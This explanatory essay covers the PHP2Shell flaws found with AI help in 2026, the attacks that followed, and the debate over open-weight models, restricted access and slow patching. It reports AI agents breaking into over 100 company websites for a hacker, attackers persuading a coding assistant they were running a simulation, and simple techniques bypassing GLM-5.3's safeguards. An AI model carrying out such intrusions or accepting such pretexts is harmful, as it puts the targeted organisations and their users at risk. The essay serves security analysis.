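On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, released urgent fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in PHP for more than a decade. The case is useful because people later published dates for each step of the repair.

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Progress |
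|---|---|---|
| Finding and reporting the first flaw | 30 July to 11 August | 12 days |
| Building and releasing the fixes | 11 August to 21 October | 71 days |
| Installing them | From 21 October | About two-thirds of exposed machines in the first week |

The search began when OpenAI invited Calif, a Californian security company, to join Patch the Planet, a programme that gives people AI models to look for flaws in open-source software. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of PHP's development, had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit it or a good way to fix it. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability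 post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

The secret was unlikely to last much longer. OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz, also using AI, independently found the same problem. Wiz found its first flaw on 19 August, eight days after Calif's report. Calif's researcher said he had not used any model or tool that others couldn't get. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix. Details leaked on 20 October, and the developers released the fixes a day earlier than planned.

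The announcement drew attackers immediately. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before it and millions by the end of the day, according to Reuters' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Governments and companies around the world took websites offline. In Britain, 32 government services were unavailable, but LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue* quotes a minister saying this was largely a precaution. Most of the visible disruption in the first days therefore came from defensive measures.

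Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. In early November, *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, described one campaign in which attackers had taken over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Wiz had not seen a complete successful attack in its own data. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, cautioned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed breaches usually come to light weeks or months later, so the early count is probably too low.

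Installation is likely to be the slowest step for many sites. Nearly half of the affected organisations in Wiz's data still had a vulnerable machine after a week. About 73 per cent of PHP installations ran versions the developers no longer supported, though volunteers and some software distributors prepared fixes for older ones. Plex, which makes software for home media servers, fixed a set of flaws in early August, but in separate attacks in mid-October, attackers could still use them against people who hadn't updated.

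### Did AI cause the October attacks?

Some security experts called the month "Black October" because the PHP announcement coincided with other serious disclosures and a series of attacks. AI clearly helped defenders find the PHP flaws, but the evidence that it helped attackers varies from case to case.

Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes the best-documented attack, which didn't involve PHP. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched AI agents try to break into more than 1,200 company websites. The hacker gave them fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and left them to work. They got into more than 100 sites, at a cost of about $50 each. Reuters identified victims from the hacker's records, and several companies confirmed an incident, but it's unclear how much data the hacker took.

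In the firewall campaign, investigators found signs that the attackers had used AI tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Microsoft said another hacker had used an AI tool to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. AI's involvement in an attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets was only speculation. AI was therefore responsible for part of what happened in October, but nobody has shown that it caused all of it. No public evidence ties these attacks to GLM-5.3, and Fagerland's hacker appeared to be using DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code.

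### Acceleration or a step change

In September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed those safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. They acknowledged that defenders could use GLM-5.3 too.

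Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought the fears were exaggerated. He argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. There would have been more attacks, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He pointed out that more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of a great change.

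By the end of the month, Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his argument but said that he was nervous about it and was no expert on security. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He still thought people would manage somehow, partly because an exploit is only one step in an attack.

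Fasano and colleagues were writing about what attackers can do, and Lambert about how much harm follows, so both could be right. Other cases support different conclusions. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) describes a campaign in April and May in which hackers persuaded an AI coding assistant that they were running a simulation. One investigator estimated that the assistant made them 30 to 50 per cent faster, which is acceleration. A hacker who can leave agents to break into 100 companies alone seems closer to a step change. But both cases involved closed models with safeguards, so they are weak evidence of what the release of GLM-5.3 did.

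A lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that the model made no difference, because nobody can monitor private copies. Investigators discovered both campaigns only because the hackers had accidentally left their systems visible on the internet, and more careful criminals would be harder to catch.

Hacktron's tests partly support Lambert. The PHP exploit has to be adapted to each target, so the company measured how long AI models took to do this. The leading closed models took hours, while the open-weight models it tested failed. If those models are representative, the remaining lag still had some value nearly eight weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow too.

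Better evidence would have to separate a change in trend from a sudden jump. Suppose serious breaches normally double every year. After two months, the monthly number would be about 12 per cent higher than at the start. If the release of an open-weight model made breaches double every six months, it would be about 26 per cent higher. With late and incomplete reporting, nobody could reliably tell these apart after two months. If the release tripled the number of breaches, the jump would probably be visible. The lack of such a jump by early November doesn't rule out a serious acceleration, but it counts against the most dramatic warnings of April, one of which was that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

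To learn more, investigators would need to record which models attackers used and how skilled the attackers were. They could also track how soon attackers exploit a vulnerability after its fix is published, and compare losses at organisations that update quickly with losses at similar ones that can't. Counting attempted attacks or disclosed vulnerabilities won't be enough, because both can rise while successful attacks fall.

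### The costs of choosing who gets access

Project Glasswing's members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and dozens of other organisations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. Many of them already had large security teams. When a member fixes a shared program, everyone who installs the fix benefits, but a hospital outside the group can't use the model to check its own custom software. European institutions have had similar difficulty getting access to Mythos 5.

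Selective access also gives a private company a lot of power over other people's security. In April, Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, in Interconnects, welcomed the delay before open models catch up but called it untenable to rely on one company to secure essential infrastructure. He thought strong open models would make it easier for outsiders to judge the danger. By mid-June, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 flaws on its public list. It had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but the Atlantic Council pointed out that the company could have published, without helping attackers, combined figures on the types of flaw and the cost of finding them.

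Competition has reduced this concentration somewhat. OpenAI runs its own programmes for defenders, and one of them led to the PHP fixes. But two is still a small number of companies to decide who may defend themselves with the best tools, particularly when both sell those tools. An independent body could choose the participants and publish its reasons, as IBBIS does for sensitive biological data.

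Restricting the strongest model can also make people feel safer than they are. The hackers in Satter's report broke into companies with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, while Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public. Organisations may also rely on ratings made with human attackers in mind. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. A company that used those ratings to put off repairs during the head start would have wasted much of it.

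### When fixes travel slowly

Some software is almost as hard to update as a physical machine. The Decoder's article gives industrial control systems and medical devices as examples, since their owners may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown or for the manufacturer to update them. A factory that stops for maintenance once a year could easily install nothing during a five-month head start.

Vaccines are slower still. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days. Testing took most of the year, and regulators did not authorise the first fully tested vaccines until December. By the end of 2021, about half of the world's population had completed an initial course, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a single dose.

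An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only those few days. A five-month delay in the virus's spread would have ended during the trials. It would have saved many lives, because hospitals could have prepared and the vaccine would have been closer to ready, but most people would still have been unprotected when the virus arrived. A dangerous biological method might therefore have to be contained for years to give as much protection as a few months of containment can give in software.

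Governments can shorten the wait by preparing before they know which pathogen they will face. They can stockpile good masks, improve ventilation, agree on trial procedures and keep vaccine factories ready. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days after a new pandemic threat is recognised.
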